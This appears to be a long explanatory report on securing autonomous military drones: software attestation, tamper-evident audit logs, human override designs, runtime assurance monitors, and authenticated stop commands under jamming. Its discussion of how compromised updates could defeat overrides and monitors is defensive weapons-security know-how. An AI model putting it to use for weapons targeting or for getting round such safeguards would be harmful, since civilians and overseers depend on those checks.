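If a drone fails the attestation check before launch, the crew can keep it on the ground and reinstall its software by cable. Most failures may be harmless. Suppose an attacker has altered one drone in 1,000, and 1 percent of the others fail the check because of interrupted updates or faulty memory. About 11 drones would fail, and only one would be dangerous. If all 1,000 failed at once, headquarters should suspect a mistake in the approved list, or an attack on it. Someone who could change the list could ground the whole fleet without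 touching a drone, so the list needs as many signatures as an update.

If headquarters is out of reach, the operator's control unit can check the drone against a stored copy of the signed list. DroneUp's *Trust Model and Design Principles* includes a disconnected mode with pre-approved packages, local checks and a later comparison of records. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a "passport" arrangement, in which the device keeps a signed verdict and shows it to whoever needs it. A drone that passed in the depot could carry a verdict valid for 48 hours, for example. Choosing the period involves the same trade-off as setting an expiry date for update statements. Reports should also be encrypted, because an enemy could use them to learn which drones still run software with known flaws.

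The drone has fewer safe options in flight. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer that restarts a device if it stops receiving fresh, favourable verdicts. This can rescue a computer from malicious software that blocks updates, but restarting a flight computer in the air could crash the drone, and an enemy could trigger the restart by jamming the link. If a drone reports unapproved software in flight, it should lose its ability to release a weapon and then return or land. This requires the weapon-release logic and flight controls to be separate from the unapproved software. If the drone only loses contact with the verifier, it could finish a reconnaissance flight under its last valid verdict.

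DroneUp hasn't yet decided how long a drone may keep flying after a mismatch or how old a report may be. The NSA recommends several uses of TPMs but doesn't require them, because those uses could make devices unavailable for some missions.

### Which weapons use these chips?

No autonomous weapon is publicly known to use an attestation chip. A 2014 Pentagon instruction requires TPMs in the computing devices the department buys, and the NSA says they are common in its desktops, laptops, tablets and servers. The NSA's guide names no weapons. Janes says the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 have strong encryption and secure data links, but neither feature shows that a drone can attest to its software. Weapon makers have good reason to keep such protections secret, so some weapons may well have these chips.

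More public information is available about research and civilian drones than about weapons. A talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) covered adding security chips to flight controllers that run PX4. *As Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Get Smarter, Can You Trust the Flight Controller?*, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, describes a flight controller with secure boot and hardware-protected keys. Neither source is evidence of what weapons contain.

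The most detailed military example comes from CASE, a DARPA research programme that followed the agency's work on the Little Bird helicopter. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a surveillance drone that sends its ground station a challenge, examines the signed answer, and accepts commands only if the station's software passes. This protects against an enemy who takes over the operator's computer, an attack that attesting only the drone would miss.

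The ground station needed two programs to measure its software. One runs in Linux, where it can examine the flight-planning software closely, but an attacker who controls Linux could make it report false results. The other runs outside Linux, on the separation kernel seL4, and checks both Linux and the first program.

*Design and Formal Verification of a Copland-based Attestation Protocol* (Petz, Jurgensen and Alexander, 2021) describes a software search of this design for attacks that would go undetected. The search found 74 before seL4's protection was taken into account. In one, the attacker waits until the first program has passed its check, corrupts it to give a false answer, and then repairs it to hide the evidence. seL4 is meant to rule out many such attacks, but only if the station started the genuine version. The researchers assumed that hardware would prove this, so the project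 didn't test whether an attestation chip could.

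## What should an audit log record, and when can it be trusted?

Attestation covers only the software a drone loaded at start-up. An audit log is a lasting record of what happened to the drone and what it did, including its updates, sensor readings, decisions and orders. It can help the owner detect an intrusion, find the cause of a failure, investigate a possible violation of the law of war, or show others that the drone's users followed the rules.

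| Use | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Detecting an intrusion | Logins, failed and rejected updates, changed settings, and messages that the drone's internal bus blocked |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Exact versions of the code, model and settings, sensor inputs, faults, and time since the last restart |
| Investigating a possible violation | The camera image behind each target report, the drone's position, the operator's commands, and what the operator could see |
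| Showing others that users kept the rules | The same entries, with evidence that nobody has changed or removed any |

Because the software is updated frequently, an audit log must record exact versions. In the earlier example of mismatched modules, category 3 meant a military truck in version 14 and a bus in version 15. An investigator can't interpret an entry reading "category 3, 87 percent" without knowing which version of the model produced it. The Lieber Institute warns that rapid over-the-air updates make it harder to keep auditable records current.

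The log should also record failed updates. One drone may reject a file with a bad signature because of a poor radio link, but if 40 drones reject files with the same unknown hash, someone is probably sending forgeries.

An investigation into a possible war crime needs the most detailed log. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilians, satisfy the rule of proportionality and take feasible precautions in each attack. The entry "truck, 87 percent" shows what the model reported, but investigators need the image to judge whether the vehicle was a truck. They also need the commander's estimate of civilian harm, which sensors do not record.

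Machine records alone may not explain a mistake. In December 2024 the crewed cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators drew on radio calls, interviews and the history of faulty equipment. The crew had wrongly believed that the ship's data link and its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft were working. A log of only the missile launch would not have shown that mistaken belief.

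### What fielded systems record

The most detailed public account of a weapon's recordings comes from the 1991 Gulf War. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot air defence system had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders could make the system shut down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February their data showed that after eight hours of continuous running, the area where the radar looked for an incoming missile had shifted by 20 percent. The shift was caused by a tiny error in the time calculation that grew for as long as the system ran.

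The Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran in Saudi Arabia until the 26th. On the 25th, a battery there that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run, which was about 20 hours. A restart of 60 to 90 seconds would have cleared the error.

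The lack of recordings also left the Patriot's success rate in doubt. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9 percent of launches.

Newer evidence is less specific, and none of it lists what an autonomous weapon records in combat. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) states that armed forces routinely record attacks by remotely controlled weapons. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that recovered drones may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. Tests of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft produce simulation and flight records, while the Army's battlefield communication prototype initially kept no log of what users did.

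Civilian robotics has a more explicit model in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), which proposes a standard recorder that continuously stores a robot's sensor and internal status data, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A hash chain links each entry in a log to all the entries before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

This is how an attestation chip updates its register, with log entries in place of component hashes.

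Suppose an operator approves target 7, but the drone strikes target 9. Someone later changes the approval in the log from target 7 to target 9. The hashes in the table start from zero and follow the toy rule from the attestation example (seven times the old hash plus the new number, keeping the last three digits).

| Original entry | Number | Hash | Number after tampering | Hash after tampering |
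|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone installs version 15 | 318 | 318 | 318 | 318 |
| Operator approves target 7 | 245 | 471 | 511 | 737 |
| Planner selects target 9 | 602 | 899 | 602 | 761 |
| Release logic arms the warhead | 130 | 423 | 130 | 457 |

If headquarters received the hash 423 before the tampering, the altered log fails the check. But if nobody outside the drone has a hash, the forger can recalculate the whole chain and the false log will pass the check.

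### Keys that the drone erases

A drone that can't report every hash can protect old entries with secret keys. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a scheme for machines that an attacker might capture. The drone and headquarters start with the same secret key, A_0. For each entry, the drone uses the current key to compute a tag from the latest hash, then derives the next key and erases the old one:

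tag_i = MAC(A_i, h_i)

A_(i+1) = H(A_i)

A MAC (message authentication code) is a short value that only someone with the key can compute. Headquarters can calculate every later key from A_0 and check every tag. An enemy who captures the drone after entry 5,000 finds only key 5,001. The enemy can't compute key 5,000 or forge the tags of earlier entries, because nobody can run the hash function backwards.

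The drone has to erase each key completely, and the software that checks the log must be correct. Journald, the logging program in most modern Linux systems, offers optional log sealing of this kind. It can, for example, seal entries with a new key every 15 minutes. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found flaws dating from 2012 that let an attacker forge past entries or cut off the end of the log without the checking tool detecting it. Version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes journald, fixed both.

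Changing the key every 15 minutes would not be often enough for a one-way drone. An enemy who took over its computer 14 minutes into an interval would have the key for everything since the interval began. Changing the key after every entry is safer, but it takes more storage. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik put the overhead of the hash and tag at 512 bits, or 64 bytes, per entry. For 60,000 entries, that is less than four megabytes.

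Headquarters also has A_0, so it could forge the entire log. That may be acceptable if headquarters only wants to find a fault, but an outside court or inspector could trust the log only if an independent party had received the hashes earlier.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow, but a Merkle tree lets an investigator do it with a short proof. The computer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the owner supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The investigator hashes the entry, joins the result with the first neighbouring hash and hashes the pair, then repeats this at each level and checks that the final hash matches the root.

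A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. At 200 bytes per entry, the whole log would take about 28 minutes to send over the hypothetical fleet's one-megabit link, while the proof would take about five milliseconds.

A similar proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, the proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels, so 21 hashes or 672 bytes here. Tree-based logs are also fast enough for a busy system. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach measured a log handling more than 1,750 events a second on ordinary computers, though a small drone's processor could be slower.

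### What cryptography can't fix

A hash proves that nobody has changed an entry since the computer hashed it, but the entry may have been false from the start. If a compromised navigation module shifts every position by three kilometres, the log will contain the wrong positions with valid hashes. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker gains control. A separate logger that takes readings directly from the sensors would help, because investigators could compare its readings with the navigation module's reports.

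An attacker may also delete the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and point out that it suits an intruder who wants to hide a break-in. The remaining entries still form a valid chain, so headquarters won't notice unless it knows how many entries there should be. Their remedy combines all the signatures into one and erases the separate ones, so an attacker can't recover a valid signature for a shorter log. Nitro, a newer civilian system, also protects against truncation, according to *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025). A drone could also write a numbered "still running" entry every second to make gaps easier to see.

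Ordinary crashes can have the same effect. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that approves or refuses the actions of civilian AI agents and saves each decision before announcing it. In 70 runs with deliberately caused faults, every announced decision had a record. When Shaw let the database confirm decisions before saving them to disk, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, but every hash chain still passed its check.

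A drone's release logic could refuse to arm the warhead until it has saved the approval to the audit log. An attacker might then disable the weapon by filling its storage, so the designers should reserve space for approval entries. They shouldn't apply the same rule to flight controls, since a full memory card could then crash the drone. The flight software could keep running and note the gap in the log later.

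Shaw also found 4,548 decisions that the system recorded but delivered too late for the client to use. Similarly, a logged approval of weapon release doesn't prove that the warhead armed. The log needs a separate entry from a sensor on the drone's arming circuit.

Some events never enter the log because nobody designed an entry for them, or because a compromised module doesn't report them. Recording messages on the bus that connects the modules would catch more than relying on each module to report its own actions, but it would still miss whatever happens inside a module.

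### A log that ends 60 seconds before impact

Suppose one of the fleet's drones flies for 20 minutes and writes 50 log entries a second, for a total of 60,000. It sends its last hash to headquarters 60 seconds before it hits and explodes against a vehicle that villagers say was a bus.

The hash covers the first 57,000 entries. The other 3,000 were probably the most important, because they recorded the final choice of target and the arming of the warhead. Flying at 30 metres a second, the drone was still 1.8 kilometres from the vehicle when it sent the hash, and it may not have chosen it as a target yet.

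If the explosion destroyed the drone's storage, headquarters has a 32-byte hash but no log to check against it, and nobody can reconstruct the log's 57,000 entries from the hash. The operator's control unit may show that someone approved a strike on a truck, but it can't show what the drone's camera captured in the last minute or whether the drone switched targets. Investigators would have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and video from other aircraft.

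If the storage survived, headquarters could check the first 57,000 entries against the hash and the last 3,000 against their tags. The tags would be good evidence unless an attacker controlled the drone during that minute or recovered a current key from the wreckage.

Sending a hash every second would close most of the gap in the evidence of tampering. Even if all 400 drones near the front flew at once, their hashes would use only about a tenth of a one-megabit-per-second link. But lost entries can't be recovered from their hashes, so before arming, the drone should also send the most important entries, such as the model version, the position, the approval and a small picture of the target. A 20-kilobyte picture would take about 0.16 seconds to send over the same link.

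Jamming could stop the record from reaching the control unit. The owner could forbid a strike until the unit confirms that it has received the record, but the enemy could then protect every truck with a jammer. A second drone flying behind could store a copy instead. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes, which would make it harder for a compromised drone to alter its earlier log entries. The second drone would also need to store the entries themselves if the first was going to explode.

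### Bandwidth, storage and captured drones

The drones can store far more than they can send. At 200 bytes per log entry, 50 entries a second use 80 kilobits a second, so 12 drones would nearly fill the shared link. Video from just one drone, at four megabits a second, would exceed the link's capacity. A 20-minute flight produces only about 600 megabytes of video and 12 megabytes of entries, so a reusable drone can store all of it until it returns. A one-way drone doesn't return, so it has to send a selection during the flight.

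The enemy may also obtain anything stored on board. A flight log could reveal where crews launch their drones and which routes they take. If a captured log showed that the model scored plain trucks at 87 percent and striped trucks at 31, the enemy would know to paint stripes on its trucks.

Encryption reduces this conflict. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the drone encrypts each entry with a separate key and then erases the key. Headquarters can recalculate the keys from A_0, but an enemy who captures the drone can't read the older entries. The drone still shouldn't record details that nobody needs. For example, a launch point accurate to ten kilometres may be enough to diagnose a navigation fault.

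The same encryption would prevent an independent investigator from reading the data on a drone found beside a destroyed bus. Kallenborn proposes examining recovered drones for evidence of autonomous attacks, which would not require the owner's cooperation, but he lists encryption and self-destruct devices among the obstacles. The hardware may still provide clues. A drone with no way to receive remote commands probably operated autonomously, and one without a suitable AI chip probably did not.

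### Transparency logs for software releases

A log at headquarters can also reveal whether every drone received the same update. The best-known model is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The logs are Merkle trees that can only grow, and anyone can check them for certificates that should not have been issued. Laurie and colleagues describe logs only for website certificates but note that the mechanism works for any kind of data, which could include software releases.

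The developers would enter the hash of every software release in a public log. A device would install an update only if the update came with proof that its hash was in the log. For a log of 1,000 releases, this proof takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

Suppose an enemy steals enough keys to sign a harmful update and secretly sends it to one unit's 40 drones. The drones reject any update that isn't in the log, so the enemy has to add it there, where the developers can see a release they never made. A supplier that signed a special version under pressure from its government would also have to log it where others could see it, or the drones would reject it.

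The enemy could try to take over the log and show the 40 drones a false copy, a weakness that Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. The false copy would have a different root, so the unit could expose it by comparing roots with another unit. A unit cut off by jamming may not be able to make that comparison.

The developers may also discover the harmful update too late. If they check the log once a day, the drones could install the update and fly before anyone notices. Requiring each release to be in the log for 12 hours before installation would give the developers time to object but would delay urgent fixes.

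An armed force could run a closed log on its own network. The entries would contain only hashes, version numbers and the drone types each release is for. The signing office, the testers and an allied country that uses the same drones could each hold a copy and sign the root. The ally could then check whether the supplier had sent it the same software as everyone else. The armed force could also publish the root alone, which would stop it from rewriting the log later and would not reveal what the releases contain.

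Fewer people watch a closed log, and they may all answer to the same commander. Neither an open nor a closed log can show whether a release is safe. The compromised SolarWinds update, for example, would have appeared in the log as a normal release.

### Gubrud and Altmann's proposal

Outsiders could also use hashes to check how a state uses its weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed this for a treaty that would ban most autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The same drone might operate either way, depending on its software. Altmann adds that even if inspectors could examine the software, the drone's owner could quickly install an autonomous version after they left. The proposal is therefore to check each attack afterwards.

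The state would record what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. It would keep this record secret. A tamper-proof device with a publicly known design, called a "glass box", would store the record's hash and the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". Inspectors from an international organisation would collect the identifiers regularly.

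A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired and a hash of the box's own data. It would also receive the identifier from the operator's console, which would show that the weapon and console were in contact. If the console's command came at 14:03:07, it could have caused a shot at 14:03:09 but not one at 14:03:05. This comparison works only if both clocks are accurate.

If inspectors later suspected an autonomous attack, they would ask for the original record and compute its hash. A match would prove that the state had not changed the record since the attack. Altmann suggests waiting months, so that the record no longer matters to the fighting, but probably not much more than a year. Inspectors could also pick attacks at random. If 25 of a state's 500 recorded attacks broke the rules, checking 20 would give about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation.

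An obvious objection is that someone who stole the database of identifiers could learn when the state attacked and how often, because the identifiers include times as well as hashes. Gubrud and Altmann say that a stolen database would contain only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but it would be true of the times only if the inspectors encrypted them.

States might also disclose only what suits them. A Merkle tree would let a state prove that one favourable entry is genuine while hiding the entries around it. The US Navy published its investigation of the Gettysburg incident with many conclusions blacked out, including the disciplinary action it took. Inspectors would need the right to choose which records they see and the period those records cover. Numbering every attack in sequence would also reveal when a record had been withheld.

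The hardest problem is that the evidence comes from the state under suspicion. That state could use a weapon without a glass box, or it could stage a video in which an operator presses a button after software has already chosen the target, in which case the hash would protect a false record. Gubrud and Altmann admit it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically. Inspectors could compare the records with outside evidence, such as a reaction too fast for a human or more separate groups of drones than the available operators could control.

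One-way drones need different rules because they destroy their glass box. Altmann suggests that, before attacking, these drones send their data to the control station, where the state would compute and store both hashes. This would preserve evidence of the operator's decision, but not of anything the drone did after its last message.

GIGA (2026), a German research institute, notes that no binding international law specifically governs autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states still disagreed in 2025 about how to define them. Altmann thinks states could start with voluntary records before a treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. For weapons that receive frequent updates, each record should also include the hash of the installed software, and the state should keep a copy of every release. Inspectors could then examine the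 version that carried out the attack, even if the state had since replaced it.

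## Will a human override still work if the software is compromised?

A human override is meant to prevent wrong strikes by letting a person stop, redirect or disable a weapon's autonomous action. On a drone compromised by a harmful update, the override works only if every part it depends on is still intact.

### Five kinds of override

| Override | What has to work | How a bad update could defeat it |
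|---|---|---|
| Approval before firing | A two-way link, an accurate display, an attentive operator, and release logic that waits for an answer | Shows a false picture, or fires without waiting |
| Abort | A link, an operator who notices in time, and a part on board that carries out the order | Ignores the order and reports that the attack is over |
| Recall | A link, navigation and flight controls | Keeps flying and reports a false position |
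| Limits on area or time | A correct position and clock on board | Changes the limits, the position or the clock |
| Permanent disabling | A link, and a part that erases the drone's keys or cuts its firing circuit | Blocks the order, or triggers it on every drone |

Once the drone is in the air, limits on its area or time of operation don't depend on a link or an alert operator. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that the risk of jamming makes such limits more necessary. The current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons that can't keep to their limits to end the engagement or get operator input.

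Whether an abort works depends heavily on timing. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response at from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose a drone begins its dive 500 metres from the target at 50 metres a second, so it hits after ten seconds. The video takes one second to reach the operator, who takes four seconds to recognise a bus and one to press the button, and the order takes another second to reach the drone. The order arrives three seconds before impact. If the video and the order each took three seconds instead, the order would arrive one second after impact.

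### Where to put the stop function

In the simplest design, the autonomy software processes a stop order like any other message. This lets the drone respond flexibly, such as by breaking off the attack and flying home. But an update that replaces the planner also replaces the code that carries out the order, and a small change to that code could make the drone confirm the order and attack anyway.

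Putting the stop function in a separate module protects it from a compromised planning module, as long as the isolation between modules holds. That protection would fail if an update replaced every module or altered the kernel beneath them.

An override offers more protection if it uses independent hardware, such as a switch in the warhead's firing circuit controlled by a small processor with its own receiver, key and power supply. The circuit should stay open unless this processor closes it, so that a power failure leaves the warhead safe. If over-the-air updates can't reach the processor, an attacker who controls the main computer still can't arm the warhead.

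The switch can't fly the drone home, though. A ten-kilogram drone that hits a bus at 180 kilometres an hour may kill people without exploding. The extra hardware also adds weight and cost to a drone that may fly only once.

### What if the operator sees a false picture?

None of these designs helps if the operator sees no reason to press the button. The information on the control unit has usually passed through the drone's software. A bad update could label a bus as a truck, send old video of an empty road, or display "attack aborted" while the drone dives. The control unit also needs updates, and a bad one could falsify the information from every drone it controls.

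If only the labels are false, an operator who sees the unprocessed video can still recognise a bus. This is much harder on a display such as a radar screen, where the target appears only as a symbol.

The operator also has to be paying attention. Boulanin and colleagues report that concentration fades during long periods of supervision and that people generally perform better in an active role. They cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

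people = vehicles + payloads + 1

One drone with one payload needs three people, and 20 such drones need 41. If all 400 of the hypothetical fleet's drones near the front flew at once, they would need 801. An army that buys cheap drones to save manpower is unlikely to provide that many people. A small crew supervising 20 drones may end up approving whatever the software proposes, especially after months of correct labels. The crew of the USS Gettysburg trusted equipment that wasn't working even though no attacker had deceived them.

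Crews therefore need some evidence that doesn't pass through the drone's main computer. A second aircraft running different software can film the target. A sensor on the arming circuit can also report whether the warhead is armed, using the independent processor's own radio.

### Runtime assurance

Software can detect some dangers more reliably than a tired operator. In runtime assurance, a simple, well-tested monitor switches control to a backup when complex software exceeds set limits. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

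ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes how to apply this method, mainly to uncrewed aircraft that need a civil aviation authority's approval. The Lieber Institute reported in June 2026 that American developers were building safeguards aligned with the standard into software for combat aircraft.

The standard divides the work among four parts. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass reading above 360 degrees. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a threshold set somewhat inside the real limit. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor signals a switch to take commands from a recovery function, such as an autopilot that turns the aircraft around, instead of the complex software. Only the monitor can operate the switch, and it can return control to the complex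 software later.

The threshold has to leave enough room for the recovery. An aircraft in a level turn flies a circle of radius

R = V² / (g × tan φ)

where V is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is its bank angle. At 30 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 92 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the drone flies another 15 metres before it turns. A drone heading straight for the edge of its permitted area must therefore cross the threshold at least 107 metres before the edge. The designers might choose 150 metres to allow for wind.

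The protection works only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can correct it. If the monitors cover 95 percent of expected flight conditions and the recovery functions cover 90 percent, the two might overlap in as few as 85 percent. ASTM requires designers to work out this overlap and limit the system to operating within it.

A monitor can easily check height, speed, position, time and whether a valid approval exists. To tell a truck from a bus, it would need a perception model about as complex as the one it supervises. The monitor also needs reliable data, since false positions from a compromised navigation module would make its checks wrong too. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard of that name, tells designers to protect the monitor from corruption by untrusted data.

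### A flight test against a hostile pilot

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe tests of a runtime assurance system called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Guardrails doesn't switch abruptly to its backup. It blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The value of λ is zero when the jet is safely inside its limits and rises towards one as it approaches them. Suppose the pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees a second while the backup calls for ten degrees a second the other way. If λ is 0.9, the jet rolls away from the boundary at five degrees a second.

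During five flights in September 2024, a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits that guardrails set on a jet's height, position and g-force. The guardrails passed all 14 test points. In one, they kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to go above and then below that range. But with a 4 g limit, the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the jet did not follow commands exactly. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

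A pilot who tries to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a harmful program that issues bad commands. But the researchers describe no attempt to alter Guardrails or feed it false data, which an attacker would also try. The pilot could disengage Guardrails, and did so at the end of one test, but a weapon's autonomy software must never be able to do this. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company commercialising this kind of technology.

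### Who may update the monitor?

Runtime assurance suits weapons that need frequent updates. ASTM says owners can upgrade the complex software after certification with few changes to the approval, because the monitor still enforces the limits. This advantage disappears if the same update can replace the monitor, since an attacker on the build server could then corrupt both the monitor and the software it checks. The standard recommends partitioning, but it includes no numbered requirement on who may update the monitor or for running it on separate hardware.

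In the hypothetical fleet, a separate office should hold the monitor's signing keys. The monitor's processor should accept new code only by cable, after a technician presses a button inside the drone. The monitor's code might then change once a year, even if the perception model changes every week.

The permitted area changes with each mission, so it can't stay fixed for a year. A commander could sign each mission's area and time limit, while the monitor's permanent code rejects any area more than 50 kilometres across or any mission longer than an hour. An enemy who forged a mission file could still put the area in the wrong place, so these files need as much protection as software updates.

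Changes to the drone's hardware can also make the monitor unsafe, even if its code is unchanged. Singletary and colleagues stress that their safety guarantees depend on the model of the aircraft used in the design. If a frontline unit fits a stronger engine and the drone flies at 40 metres a second, its turning radius at the same bank angle grows to 163 metres, so the 150-metre margin is too small.

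### A stop command that the enemy could use

A simple monitor can't reliably tell a bus from a truck, so crews still need a way to stop a faulty drone remotely. But an enemy could forge the stop command to ground the fleet, replay a recording of a genuine one, or jam the link so the command never arrives. Leaving out the command would prevent the enemy from misusing it, but the crew then couldn't stop a drone after discovering that its update was bad.

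Authentication protects against forged and replayed commands. The control unit adds a message authentication code and a counter to each command. If the drone last accepted command 57, it rejects a recording of command 41, even though the recording carries a valid code.

The common drone protocol MAVLink makes command authentication optional. If a drone's makers leave it off, anyone who can transmit to the drone may be able to order it to stop or fly elsewhere.

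Two-person approval protects against a single corrupt operator or stolen key, but two people who see the same false picture may both approve a strike on a bus. Arming a warhead or permanently disabling the fleet should require two people. One person should be able to order a temporary stop, because a mistaken stop usually means only a lost mission, but civilians can die if a necessary stop is missed.

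When permission to fire expires automatically, the release hardware allows a strike only while it has a recent signed permission, which the crew must keep renewing. The crew can therefore stop an attack by doing nothing. However, an enemy can also stop the attack by jamming the renewals, without having to forge a stop command.

A drone can also enter a safe state when it loses contact, by disarming and then circling, returning, landing or destroying itself. Each choice has drawbacks. Jamming that cuts contact may also disrupt the navigation the drone needs to return, and the enemy might follow it back to its crew. Landing could give the enemy an intact drone, and self-destruction is dangerous over a village.

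### A loitering munition with a jammed link

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. Suppose a crew launches one at 14:00 with enough battery for 40 minutes. The enemy jams its link to the crew at 14:10. At 14:12, another crew discovers that the latest software update labels buses as military trucks.

| Measure | What happens | Time it can still strike after 14:12 |
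|---|---|---|
| Authenticated abort | The order never arrives | 28 minutes |
| Two-person approval of each strike | No new approval can arrive | None, unless the crew had already approved a target |
| Five-minute permission, last renewed at 14:10 | The permission expires at 14:15 | 3 minutes |
| Safe state after one minute without contact | The drone disarms at 14:11 and turns back | None |

At 30 metres a second, the munition could fly about 50 kilometres in 28 minutes, but only 5.4 kilometres in three minutes. These results assume the measures run outside the compromised software. If the bad update can skip the approval or reset the timer, the munition may keep attacking until its battery runs out. The timer should also use its own clock, since false satellite signals could otherwise extend the permission.

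The measures that protect the bus also protect enemy trucks. If a drone disarms whenever it loses contact, an enemy could protect a convoy by putting a jammer on one truck. The drone would also lose much of the benefit of onboard target recognition.

No single time limit suits every mission. Boulanin and colleagues likewise conclude that the right combination of controls depends on the weapon, its surroundings and its users. For an attack on a radar station in an empty area, a 30-minute permission may be reasonable, because a mistake is less likely to hit civilians. On a road that buses use, the crew might choose 30 seconds and accept that jamming will let some trucks escape.

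### The F-35 "kill switch" dispute

Countries that buy foreign weapons also worry about a stop command they don't control. In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European media reported fears that Washington could remotely disable exported F-35s, which are crewed fighter jets. The Pentagon office in charge of the programme replied, "There is no kill switch," according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025).

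TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a kill switch in the F-35. Switzerland's defence department denied that anyone could block the jets remotely. Belgium's chief of defence said only that he had "no indication" that it was possible. Much of the F-35 programme is secret, so outsiders can't rule out a hidden switch, but the public evidence gives no reason to believe there is one.

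The jets' dependence on American support is much better documented. TWZ reports that facilities in the United States process the mission data files that help an F-35 avoid enemy air defences. US policy bars the partner countries that use these facilities from testing independently outside the continental United States. Israel is the only foreign operator that has negotiated the right to fly its jets outside the main logistics network and install its own software.

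Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be much more likely to be shot down. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) included a warning that delayed upgrades could make a whole fleet inoperable. A remote switch could work within seconds, but an owner might be able to block its command. Withholding updates works more slowly, but authentication can't prevent it because there is no command to reject.

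A supplier can also restrict a service that weapons use in flight. *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (The Insider, October 2026) reported a new speed limit on Starshield, SpaceX's military-grade satellite service. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military communications specialist, said terminals on drones now worked only up to about 160 kilometres an hour. He said the change came without warning and disrupted several missions.

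Accounts differ on who imposed the limit and whether it ended. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) reported a restoration in October. But *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that two Ukrainian soldiers said in November that the limits were still in place. Musk said the US government decides how Ukraine may use Starshield. President Zelensky said SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue, an explanation he rejected.

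If a drone disarms as a safety measure when it loses contact, the company that runs its satellite link can disarm it by cutting off the service, without forging a command or changing the drone's software. The owner can reduce this risk by letting the drone also receive signed permissions through a second route, such as a radio relay on another aircraft.

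## How much testing and legal review does each update need?

Stop commands and software limits deal with a bad update after launch. Officials can also keep it off the drones by refusing to approve it. In the United States, an update can reopen three approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | Main evidence | What can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate: formal acceptance of the cybersecurity risk of running a system on military networks | An authorizing official | Scans, lists of known flaws, cyber tests | A new connection, component or known flaw |
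| Test and evaluation: checks of performance and safety | The armed service that owns the weapon; the Pentagon's test office oversees large programmes | Simulations, bench tests, realistic trials | A change in what the weapon does |
| Legal review: a check that the weapon is lawful | A government lawyer | The weapon's design, intended use and expected effects | A change in its use or effects |

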